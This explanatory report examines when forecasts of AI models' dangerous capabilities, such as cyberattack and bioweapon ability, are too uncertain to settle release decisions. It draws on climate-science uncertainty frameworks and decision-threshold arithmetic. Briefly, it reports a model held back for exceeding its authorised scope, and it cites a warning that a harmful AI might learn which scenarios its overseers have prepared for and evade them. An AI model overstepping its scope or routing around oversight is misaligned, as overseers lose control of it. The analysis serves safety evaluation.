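# When AI capability forecasts are too uncertain to guide deployment decisions

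## The forecasts that deployment decisions depend on

A capability forecast is an estimate, with its uncertainty, of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do now or what a later model will be able to do. Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rely on these forecasts to make deployment decisions, which cover whether to release a model or use it internally, who gets access, and which safeguards to apply. The main concern is a few abilities that could do great harm if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. If a new model plainly lacks these abilities, its developer can sell it to anyone. If the model has them, or might, the developer needs some mix of filters, monitoring, customer vetting and delay, which cost money and make the model less useful to honest users.

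### What a developer can choose

Deployment decisions involve more than whether to release a model, and OpenAI made most kinds of them between September and November 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes the release's much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a malicious user requests them or the model takes them unprompted. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a separate security model, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It held that model back in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils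 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company is also a deployment decision, since employees then use it on the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different precautions for research, internal use and public release.

Companies used to normally release models in full without special safeguards, on the argument that a model that cannot do dangerous things is safe to release. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this reasoning in January 2025, when low test scores still supported it. In that article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. In April, OpenAI still argued in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous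 capabilities, that even without safeguards its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. In July, the company released ChatGPT Agent and rated it "high" for biological risk, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) recalls, so Shlegeris's prediction came true for OpenAI and biology about six months after he made it.

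When models were far from dangerous, a rough forecast was enough to show it. As models get closer, developers need to know how close they are, and to which dangerous abilities. They therefore define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks, High and Critical. High covers models that make attacks much easier to carry out on a large scale, and Critical covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help.

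### Three estimates

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to know whether it can help with cyberattacks. The developer has 100 practice systems for the model to attack, and its own rule requires stronger safeguards before release if the model breaks into 50 or more. The developer needs three estimates and cannot get them all from the same evidence.

The developer first needs to know what the finished model can do when a determined user gets the best out of it. To estimate this, the developer runs a capability test (also called an evaluation), which is a set of tasks given to the model. Suppose the model breaks into 30 systems, which is below the limit. That count depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training to bring out the model's best performance. It depends in particular on the harness, the software that handles the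 model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. A real attacker will pick whatever harness works best, so the relevant number is the highest count that anybody could reach with the tools already available.

The difference can be large. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as it does in its own products, the same model scored 38.3% with no retraining. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the mechanism is easy to follow and hard to dispute. An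 equal proportional gain would take the model in the example from 30 break-ins to about 86.

A developer also cannot allow for a better harness by multiplying its scores by three, because the gain varies between tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes harnesses that researchers built around three of the public games and then tried on the others. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and stayed at 0% in another game. Testers can only find out how much a better harness adds by building it and running the test again, and outside testers seldom have time for that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. Under a standard that several testing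 organisations have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. A low score from such a short test is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the model's best performance.

The second estimate is how much the model's capability will grow after release. Users write better tools, discover better prompts and sometimes train the model further, so a model that was below the limit on release day can pass it a year later with no action by the developer. In the example, a developer that gets 42 break-ins from its best harness, and expects new tools to add between 5 and 20, should not treat the remaining gap of 8 as a safety margin. This growth matters more when a company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot take them back. A company that runs the model on its own computers can test it again and tighten the safeguards.

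A possible example of such growth comes from Strands Agents, a toolmaker. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 inside the toolmaker's own harness, against an official 30.16%. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a harness that only replays human moves scores 100% on the public games, so this vendor's claim about its own product needs an independent check on hidden ones. If the result holds up, anyone who planned around the official figure would have badly underestimated the model.

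The developer also has to estimate when its next model will cross the threshold, because safeguards take time to build. If they take six months and the next model is four months away, the developer must start building them before it has a model to test, or accept a delay. This estimate requires extrapolation, and two common tools for it are time horizons and scaling laws. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Forecasters plot this length for successive models and extend the line. A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's performance and its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. It can describe, for instance, how much a model's error falls with each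 tenfold increase in computing power.

How much to trust the resulting dates depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Checking calibration requires a record of past forecasts with known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, finds that the field lacks such a record, though it credits scaling laws and trends in computing power with some real predictive value.

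### Uncertain but sufficient, precise but baseless

The rest of this report is about when a capability forecast rests on too little theory or data to support a given deployment decision. The width of the forecast's error margin is a poor guide to this.

Suppose the testers in the example disagree, and can only say that a determined attacker would get the model to break into between 60 and 95 of the 100 systems. The model needs the stronger safeguards anywhere in that range, so the disagreement doesn't change the decision. Uncertainty begins to matter when the range includes a decision threshold, the point at which a different action becomes best. OpenAI was in a similar position in December 2025. Its models' scores had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company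 did not know which future model would reach its High level for cyberattacks. Axios reported that it decided to plan and test as though each new model could. Preparing too early seemed to have few enough drawbacks that the company did not need to predict the date.

A forecast can also fail by looking more exact than it is. The 30 break-ins out of 100 have a standard margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09), so the whole range is below 50. But that margin covers only chance variation on tasks of this kind with this harness, not the possibility that a better harness would give 86. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another AI research non-profit, still counts such results among the best evidence the industry has. Both can be right,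 because the best available evidence may still be too weak for a particular decision.

The same mistake is easy to make when forecasting future models. A straight line through OpenAI's two capture-the-flag scores rises by about 16 points a month and reaches 100% around the turn of the year. Because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, the fit is no evidence that scores will keep rising at that rate. It also doesn't show whether a model with a full score could attack real systems. OpenAI did not publish a date for reaching 100%, and its plan did not need one.

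Whether a forecast is good enough depends on the decision and who is making it. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently, because they weigh the harms and benefits differently or have different options. A 10% chance that a model can carry out serious attacks may justify restricting access for a month but not abandoning the model.

### The pace of change in 2026

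In 2026, evidence about model capabilities went out of date within weeks. Developers with weak forecasts therefore could not rely on waiting for better evidence, as they often could if models improved slowly.

ARC-AGI-3 gives one measure of this. At its release in March 2026, the best score on the hidden games was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score is comparable to the March one because it comes from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison and acknowledges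 that TNW had printed it too. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large change.

The scoring rule magnifies it somewhat. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. A model that finished every level could climb from 6% to 63% just by playing more efficiently. However, inefficient play alone does not explain the March scores. Testers stop a model at roughly five times the human number of moves, so a model that finished every level would score at least about 4%. The March models scored lower than that because they left most levels unfinished.

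Before launch, ARC Prize's staff also forecast that AI models would need many more moves than people, even in games the models solved. The staff had designed the games and tested them on about 500 members of the public, but less than six months later Astra, with OpenAI's memory features switched on, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Cyber capability advanced just as fast. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High, below Critical, because in testing the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and on 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical. OpenAI released it publicly two days later. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts on an internal test using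 recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, and no model succeeded against a fully protected target. OpenAI still tightened the default limits on high-risk requests, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research.

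## Kinds and degrees of uncertainty

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A developer could truthfully say this when good evidence puts the chance at 2%, when it has no idea of the chance, or when its testers disagree about what the capability would look like. Economists, risk analysts and climate scientists have developed ways to tell these cases apart, mostly before large AI models existed.

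### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they do not. A fire insurer, for example, faces risk. It cannot tell which houses will burn, but it can estimate from its records how many will and set its prices accordingly. Under what later writers call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them.

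For the developer with 100 practice systems, chance variation in the score is a risk, but the possible gain from a better harness is closer to Knightian uncertainty, because there is no long record of similar models and harnesses from which to work out a frequency.

Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, ask whether a probability is good enough to act on. They set aside the argument, made by some statisticians, that a probability is always available because anyone who had to bet on an outcome would have to pick some odds. They call a probability decision-relevant if the person who holds it, or who must decide, thinks it will be reliable under a wide range of conditions. An expert may give a model a 20% chance of passing some limit, know that the figure is unreliable, and sensibly refuse to bet on it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities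 in the light of new evidence, does not solve this problem, because it can be applied to unreliable probabilities as easily as to reliable ones.

Knight's distinction assumes that the possible outcomes are known. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, dropped that assumption in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in Nature. His grid separates how well people know the possible outcomes from how well they know the probabilities.

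| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities well founded | Risk | Ambiguity |
| Probabilities poorly founded | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

In this grid, ambiguity means disagreement about what the outcome is. Two testers may agree that a model finds flaws in nine out of ten old programs but disagree about whether that makes it a weapon or a repair tool. Ignorance means that people cannot list everything that might happen. STEPS Centre's *Uncertainty and incomplete knowledge*, a course page built around a lecture by Stirling, warns of strong pressure to play down such gaps and treat everything as risk.

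Smith and Stern also distinguish four kinds of uncertainty, but confusingly they call Knightian uncertainty "ambiguity" and Knight's risk "imprecision". Their other two kinds are not in Knight's scheme. Intractability means that no one can carry out, or even write down, a relevant calculation. Indeterminacy means that there is no precise value to find, which includes cases where people differ about what chance is reasonable to take. For example, before the first atomic bomb test, scientists estimated a nonzero chance that it would destroy the Earth's atmosphere, and more physics could not have determined how small that chance had to be for the test to be acceptable.

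Capability forecasts involve both intractability and indeterminacy. A model's best possible score is intractable because nobody can try every prompt, tool and harness on it. What a model "can" do is also partly indeterminate, because the answer depends on how much money, time and expert help the tester allows, and people have to choose those limits. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More test tasks reduce imprecision, and better theory or a longer record can turn ambiguity into imprecision, but none of these will settle how much risk is acceptable.

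Researchers on decision-making use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which several of these problems occur together. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND gave the usual definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. This definition adds disagreement to the earlier problems, so a government is deeply uncertain if one adviser puts the probability that a model could help to build a weapon at 2% and another puts it at 40%, even if both estimates are firm.

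### A ladder of precision

A forecaster who knows what kind of uncertainty they face still has to decide how exact an answer to give. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) sets out a procedure for this, written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate science for governments. An assessor starts with the most exact kind of statement and moves to the next most exact kind whenever they cannot defend the current one, giving their reasons in writing.

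1. Full probability distribution. Can the assessor defend a probability for every range of values? They must justify the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leave a 5% chance of a lower value and a 5% chance of a higher one. They must also look for any process or assumption that would push these much further apart, and explain why they rejected other shapes for the curve.
2. Bounds. Can the assessor defend the two percentiles without knowing the shape between them? Such bounds should turn out wrong about 10% of the time, so an assessor who makes them wide enough never to be wrong has also failed.
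3. Order-of-magnitude estimate. Is there a rough size that survives a change of assumptions? The assessor may work in powers of ten or in something finer, such as a factor of two, as long as they declare the scale.
4. Expected direction. Can the assessor say whether the quantity will rise or fall, and why the opposite would be a surprise? The arguments for one direction must be clearly stronger.
5. Ambiguous direction. Are there plausible arguments both ways? The assessor then sets out both, with the assumptions that would tip the balance.
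6. Effective ignorance. If the arguments for any change are so weak that they stretch plausibility, the assessor says so. Too little is known about what drives the quantity to give its value, its bounds or even its direction of change.

People easily confuse the bottom two rungs. The path of a well-understood but unpredictable quantity belongs on the fifth, because experts can explain what would push it up or down. Effective ignorance means that they lack such explanations, though they may still know a great deal about the subject in general.

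Kandlikar and colleagues tried the procedure on a chart from the IPCC's 2001 report. The chart showed how far various substances had warmed or cooled the planet since 1750, measured in watts per square metre. Scientists understood greenhouse gases well enough to give a full probability distribution. But the IPCC rated scientific understanding of the effect of sulphate particles, which come largely from burning coal and oil, as low, and Kandlikar and colleagues thought that a full distribution would amount to inventing information. Bounds would be acceptable only if the assessors could argue that the true value was unlikely to lie far outside them. Otherwise, they could give an order of magnitude or, failing that, just the direction, because there were good reasons to expect sulphates to cool the planet.

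The IPCC rated understanding of mineral dust as very low, and published estimates of its effect ranged from cooling to warming, which suggests the fifth rung. But the chart implied more knowledge than the IPCC claimed, because it gave dust a vertical line much like the error bars of the better-known substances. A reader would naturally take the ends of that line for bounds, though the IPCC warned elsewhere in the report that the ranges had no statistical basis.

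The same steps work for a capability forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's last four models, released six months apart, broke into 3, 8, 17 and 30 of its 100 practice systems. The developer wants to know how many the next model will break into. If the score rises by 13 again, the next model will break into 43. If the rises keep growing as they have so far (5, 9, 13 and now 17), it will break into 47. If the score grows by the same proportion as last time, it will break into 53. The forecaster cannot tell from four points which curve is right, so they cannot justify the shape of a distribution and move down from the top rung.

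Bounds of 43 and 53 are too narrow because plausible changes could push the result well outside them. A better harness might take the model to 90, and training it to refuse such tasks might hold it at 30. The forecaster could widen the bounds to 30 and 90, but has no track record to support a claim that these would be wrong about one time in ten. The forecaster can still give a rough size. Under each of these assumptions the answer is about 50, to within a factor of two, so the forecast belongs on the third rung. If the rule requires stronger safeguards at 50 break-ins, the developer cannot tell from this forecast whether the next model will need them. The forecast would be precise enough if the threshold were 10, since the whole range lies above it.

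The rung depends on the quantity being forecast as well as the model. The developer might instead ask whether the new model will raise or lower the number of successful attacks on real companies. Attackers would use the model to find flaws, and defenders would use it to fix them. Without evidence on which group gains more, the forecast drops to the fifth rung.

Kandlikar and colleagues expected two complaints: that policymakers need one consistent measure, and that an assessor who uses probabilities only when it suits them is being inconsistent. They reply that "we just do not know" can be more useful than a precise figure that no evidence supports. This is a fair answer for reporting, but someone who must act on a fifth-rung forecast still needs a rule for choosing without probabilities. The procedure is also weak because assessors choose the rung by judgement. It has no numerical test for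 when arguments in favour of one direction are strong enough, so two careful teams could place the same evidence on neighbouring rungs, although their written reasons would at least let an outsider see why.

AI developers have no agreed equivalent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as scores, probability-impact tables or full distributions, but that specific guidance is lacking on how to present them without hiding the uncertainty. The paper also warns that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

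### Likelihood and confidence

A forecaster could always give a probability and say how much they trust it, instead of choosing a rung. *Observational constraints on future climate* (Allen, Booth and colleagues, 2004), a paper for an IPCC workshop, argued for this. It compared two statements that scientists at the time might both have called likely. One was that human activity would warm the planet by 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade over the next few decades, under a standard emissions scenario. The other was that warming from greenhouse gases would increase the Asian summer monsoon rains. Allen and colleagues expected new data and better models to change the monsoon estimate but leave the warming estimate much as it was. The word "likely" alone would hide that difference, so they proposed that the IPCC report likelihood first and then, separately, confidence, by which they meant the degree of agreement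 among experts and modelling groups.

Kandlikar and colleagues thought that this would produce nonsense. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain tomorrow is nearly certain of rain, and cannot sensibly add that they have very low confidence in the forecast. They also predicted that analysts would leave out low-confidence likelihoods because these were awkward to explain, so reports would fill up with what scientists understood best. Kandlikar and colleagues would have put the monsoon forecast on the fifth rung, since the climate models of the day gave conflicting results on whether the rains would increase.

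The rain example is convincing because a figure as extreme as 99% requires strong evidence, but the argument does not work for probabilities near 50%. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and a second, bent coin has never been tossed. The best estimate for each may be a 50% chance of heads. If each coin then gives 15 heads in 20 tosses, the estimate for the first stays at about 50% (5,015 / 10,020). Somebody who began by treating every possible bias of the bent coin as equally likely would move to about 73% ((15 + 1) / (20 + 2)). The two original estimates were equal, but the first deserved far more trust. Allen and colleagues were therefore right that confidence can vary independently of likelihood, and Kandlikar and colleagues were right that it cannot do so near 0% or 100%.

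The IPCC's practice was uneven. In its Fourth Assessment Report, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the working group on physical science mostly stated likelihoods, while the group on impacts used both likelihood and confidence. The heads of the working groups met at Stanford in July 2010 to agree on a common approach. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out that approach, which keeps both measures. Confidence, as SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* summarises it, rests on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. It also depends on how far experts agree, and report authors express it in words, from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is a probability stated in words with fixed meanings, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very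 likely" at least 90%.

The rule that connects them largely answers the objection. Authors may state the likelihood of an event when their confidence is high or very high. When it is lower, they generally report the confidence alone, or just describe the evidence and the level of agreement. The guidance also has its own series of steps, similar to the ladder, from a variable whose direction is unclear, through direction, order of magnitude and range, to a full distribution. Smith and Stern valued the common vocabulary but wanted more help for scientists who cannot meet the conditions for giving a probability. Forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities are often in that position. Under the IPCC's rule, "a 10% chance that the model can attack well-protected systems" would be acceptable only if strong evidence supported the 10%.

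In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three components of confidence in national security judgements: how reliable the available evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how far new information could move the estimate. In their survey experiments, each component separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions.

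Suppose that testers estimate a 30% chance that a new model can attack well-protected systems. The evidence is poor, and experts' estimates range from 5% to 70%. If a realistic two-week test could show whether the model has this capability, the estimate would have a 30% chance of rising to 100% and a 70% chance of falling to 0%. The average is still 30%, but the developer would know the answer before deciding. Now suppose instead that nobody can build a realistic test, and that a year of further work would leave the estimate between 25% and 35%. The initial estimate is "low confidence" in both cases, but the developer has little reason to wait for more information in the second.

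Disagreement among its members is the kind of uncertainty a team is most likely to hide. Kandlikar and colleagues cite experiments in which people found sources that agreed on a vague estimate more credible than sources that gave precise but conflicting ones. Testers who want their report to be believed therefore have a reason to agree on a vague statement, even when the decision-maker would learn more from hearing that one of them said 5% and another 70%.

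### Outcomes nobody has conceived

Kandlikar and colleagues' procedure begins by defining the variable, so even "effective ignorance" refers to a quantity that someone has already identified. A harm that nobody has thought of does not appear on the ladder. They recognised this problem and criticised standard probability methods for assuming that analysts know every possible outcome beforehand. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) applies the point to the most capable AI models, whose possible harms include "unknown unknowns" with unknown probabilities.

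Past incidents are of limited use in finding such harms. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that attracted attention. Even a complete database would contain only what has already happened. They list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem, and cite a warning that published lists of AI risks can look complete when they are not.

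Some developers' own rules do little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these rulebooks partly on whether the developer commits to searching for unknown risks before release, for instance through open-ended attempts to make the model misbehave. One framework received 0% on this criterion. Its developer had human experts probe its models but did not ask them to look for new kinds of risk. To set a threshold for a capability, the framework requires, among other things, a causal path to severe harm and a test that tracks it. These conditions are sensible, but a harm that nobody has yet described cannot meet them.

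*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Knightian uncertainty covers only events that people can list, so it excludes the last group. The paper proposes shrinking that group by having one team write detailed stories of disasters and another put numbers on them.

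Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an existing American exercise in terrorism insurance. In one round, the organisers described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, and gave the wind speed and direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses, although no such attack had ever happened. For AI, an agency would write a similar scenario, such as a terrorist using a model to design a nerve agent and spreading it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and what it would cost. The agency would add the result to its running total, publish it and start on the next scenario.

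They compare this mathematically with an analyst who does not speculate systematically and considers an imaginable risk only with probability π. If the event occurs on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, that analyst's estimate of yearly losses is off by an average of (π − 1) × λ × ξ. Suppose a disaster would happen once in 50 years and cost $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of considering it would underestimate yearly losses by $150 million on average.

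This supports speculation less than it seems to, because the formula measures error against the speculators' own estimate. If the underwriters' figures are wrong, ignoring them may not be a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that when no disaster has occurred, the estimates can't be checked against real losses. They allow for errors in the loss estimates, but in that part of the analysis they assume the errors average out to zero. They also consider the case in which frightened underwriters exaggerate. To guard against this, they separate the people who write the stories from those who estimate the probabilities, so that the estimators can read a lurid story sceptically and give it a very low frequency.

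Kandlikar and colleagues describe two psychological findings that bear on whether this would work. People tend to underestimate the probability of a catch-all category such as "anything else", which is a good reason to fill it with specific stories. But breaking an event into its components tends to make it seem more likely, and this could still affect underwriters who are separate from the storytellers, because they read the detailed story. The underwriters also produce a number, which belongs near the top of the ladder, even though the evidence may support only a direction or nothing at all. The stories look more useful than the numbers. A developer that has read the subway story can check whether its model will design nerve agents and watch for users who ask it to, whatever the probability.

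Some outcomes will remain unimagined however many stories people write. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have speculated at length may feel they have covered everything and underestimate what is left. They add that an AI system with harmful aims might learn which scenarios its overseers have prepared for and choose something else, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret. Terrorism insurers do not have this problem with their own models.

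## When uncertainty changes the decision

A developer that cannot say how likely its model is to be dangerous may still know what to do about it. The right choice also depends on the consequences of each option, so it makes sense to start with the decision and then consider the forecast. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives similar advice to people who design safety tests. They should first identify the decision, then the threats that matter to it, then the capabilities those threats require, and finally the level at which a capability counts as dangerous.

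### The decision threshold

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. The figures in this example are invented. Safeguards would cost C = $20 million, mostly in monitoring, customer vetting and lost sales. If the model is dangerous and the developer releases it without safeguards, the expected harm is L = $1,000 million. Assume for now that safeguards prevent all of this harm.

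| Cost, in millions of dollars | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 20 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing without safeguards then has an expected loss of p × L, where L = 1,000, and releasing with them always costs C = 20. The two are equal when p = C/L = 20/1,000 = 0.02, so the developer should add the safeguards only if p is above 2%.

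Weather forecasters use the same formula. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather-forecasting system, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). The paper uses it to calculate how much a forecast is worth to different users, since some should act on a small chance of a severe storm and others only when the storm is nearly certain.

A forecast is too uncertain for a decision when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of the decision threshold. Suppose the developer's testers can only say that p is between 0.1 and 0.6. Despite this wide range, the developer should add safeguards, because releasing without them would cost between 100 and 600 on average, against 20 with them. Now suppose the testers narrow p to between 0.01 and 0.04. This forecast is much more precise, but it doesn't settle the decision, because releasing without safeguards would cost between 10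 and 40 on average, which could be more or less than 20.

The test only works if the range includes everything the evidence leaves open. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on methods for finding such ranges, an approach he calls partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that the analyst combines the data with only credible assumptions and reports the resulting bounds instead of a single number. More data of the same kind may not narrow these bounds, just as more practice systems would not show what a better harness could do.

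Manski also describes how medical researchers often recommend keeping an existing treatment when a trial shows no difference between it and a new one, even though the trial may have been unable to detect a difference. A developer makes a similar mistake if it treats p as zero and releases a model because its tests "found no evidence" of danger, when the results may be consistent with a p of 0.04.

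### What moves the threshold

The threshold is only as reliable as the two costs. If the harm could be anywhere from 200 to 5,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 down to 0.004. A range of 0.1 to 0.6 for p still supports safeguards, because it never falls below the threshold, but a firm estimate of p = 0.03 could now be on either side. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm will use L = 100 and a threshold of 0.2. At p = 0.1 it would release the model without safeguards, although the public would be better off with them.

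Doctors have tried to measure such thresholds and found that people's judgement can be far from the formula. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of when to treat a patient who might have tuberculosis. Calculations put the threshold at about a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that the doctors felt worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and this regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The threshold also depended heavily on how dangerous it was to wait. For hospital patients with HIV, doctors' choices in hypothetical cases implied a threshold of 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable.

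Safeguards that only partly work raise the threshold too. If they prevent half the harm, releasing with safeguards costs 20 + 500p, which is less than 1,000p only when p is above 0.04. In general, the threshold is C/(e × L), where e is the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent. The model is as dangerous as before, but the forecast of 0.01 to 0.04, which was too uncertain to settle the decision when the safeguards worked fully, now supports releasing the model without safeguards.

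The developer can also withhold the model. Suppose that would cost 100 in lost business. If safeguards stop half the harm, the best choice is to release without them when the probability is below 0.04, release with them when it is between 0.04 and 0.16, and withhold the model when it is above 0.16. The forecast of 0.1 to 0.6, which was good enough when the safeguards worked fully, now leaves the developer unsure whether to release the model. The developer therefore needs an estimate of what each action would achieve as well as a forecast of the model's capability. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about policy, that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance.

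### What it is worth to find out

A developer whose forecast falls on both sides of the threshold can try to learn more before it decides. In the earlier example, where safeguards work fully, both options cost 20 when p is 0.02. If the developer could find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, it would need safeguards only 2% of the time, at an average cost of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. Perfect information would therefore be worth 20 − 0.4 = 19.6.

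Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the developer adds safeguards to every flagged model.

- The test raises an alarm in 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.4% of cases, so safeguards cost 0.114 × 20 = 2.28 on average.
- It misses a dangerous model in 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of cases, which costs 0.004 × 1,000 = 4.
- The total is 6.28, so the test is worth 20 − 6.28 = 13.72.

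The developer has to weigh this against the losses from delay. If each day of waiting means a loss of 1, the test is worth running if it takes 13 days but not 14.

The test is worth most at the threshold, because it can only help if its result might change the decision. In *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, de Rooij and colleagues apply this principle to medical tests and give formulas for the two probabilities between which a test is useful. With the developer's figures, these are about 0.25% and 8.4%. Outside that range, neither an alarm nor a pass would move the probability of danger across 2%.

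At p = 0.1, for example, a pass would only reduce the probability to about 0.024, so the developer would need safeguards whatever the result. Perfect information would still be worth 18, because it would save the developer the cost of safeguards nine times out of ten. A better test can therefore be worth developing even when the forecast is enough to decide what to do today.

The developer can decide whether to test without knowing p exactly. This test is worth at least 5.9 for any p from 0.01 to 0.04. If each day of delay reduces that value by 1, a five-day test is worth running across the whole range.

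All of this assumes the developer knows how often its test makes mistakes, which it usually does not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the value of a clean result depends on how often a dangerous model would reveal itself. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable model does so for 1 in 200. By Kaur's formula, 458 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds of danger tenfold, which lowers the probability from 4% to about 0.4%, well below the threshold. If both rates are ten times lower, 520 clean prompts only reduce the probability from 4% to about 3.1%, and the developer still needs safeguards.

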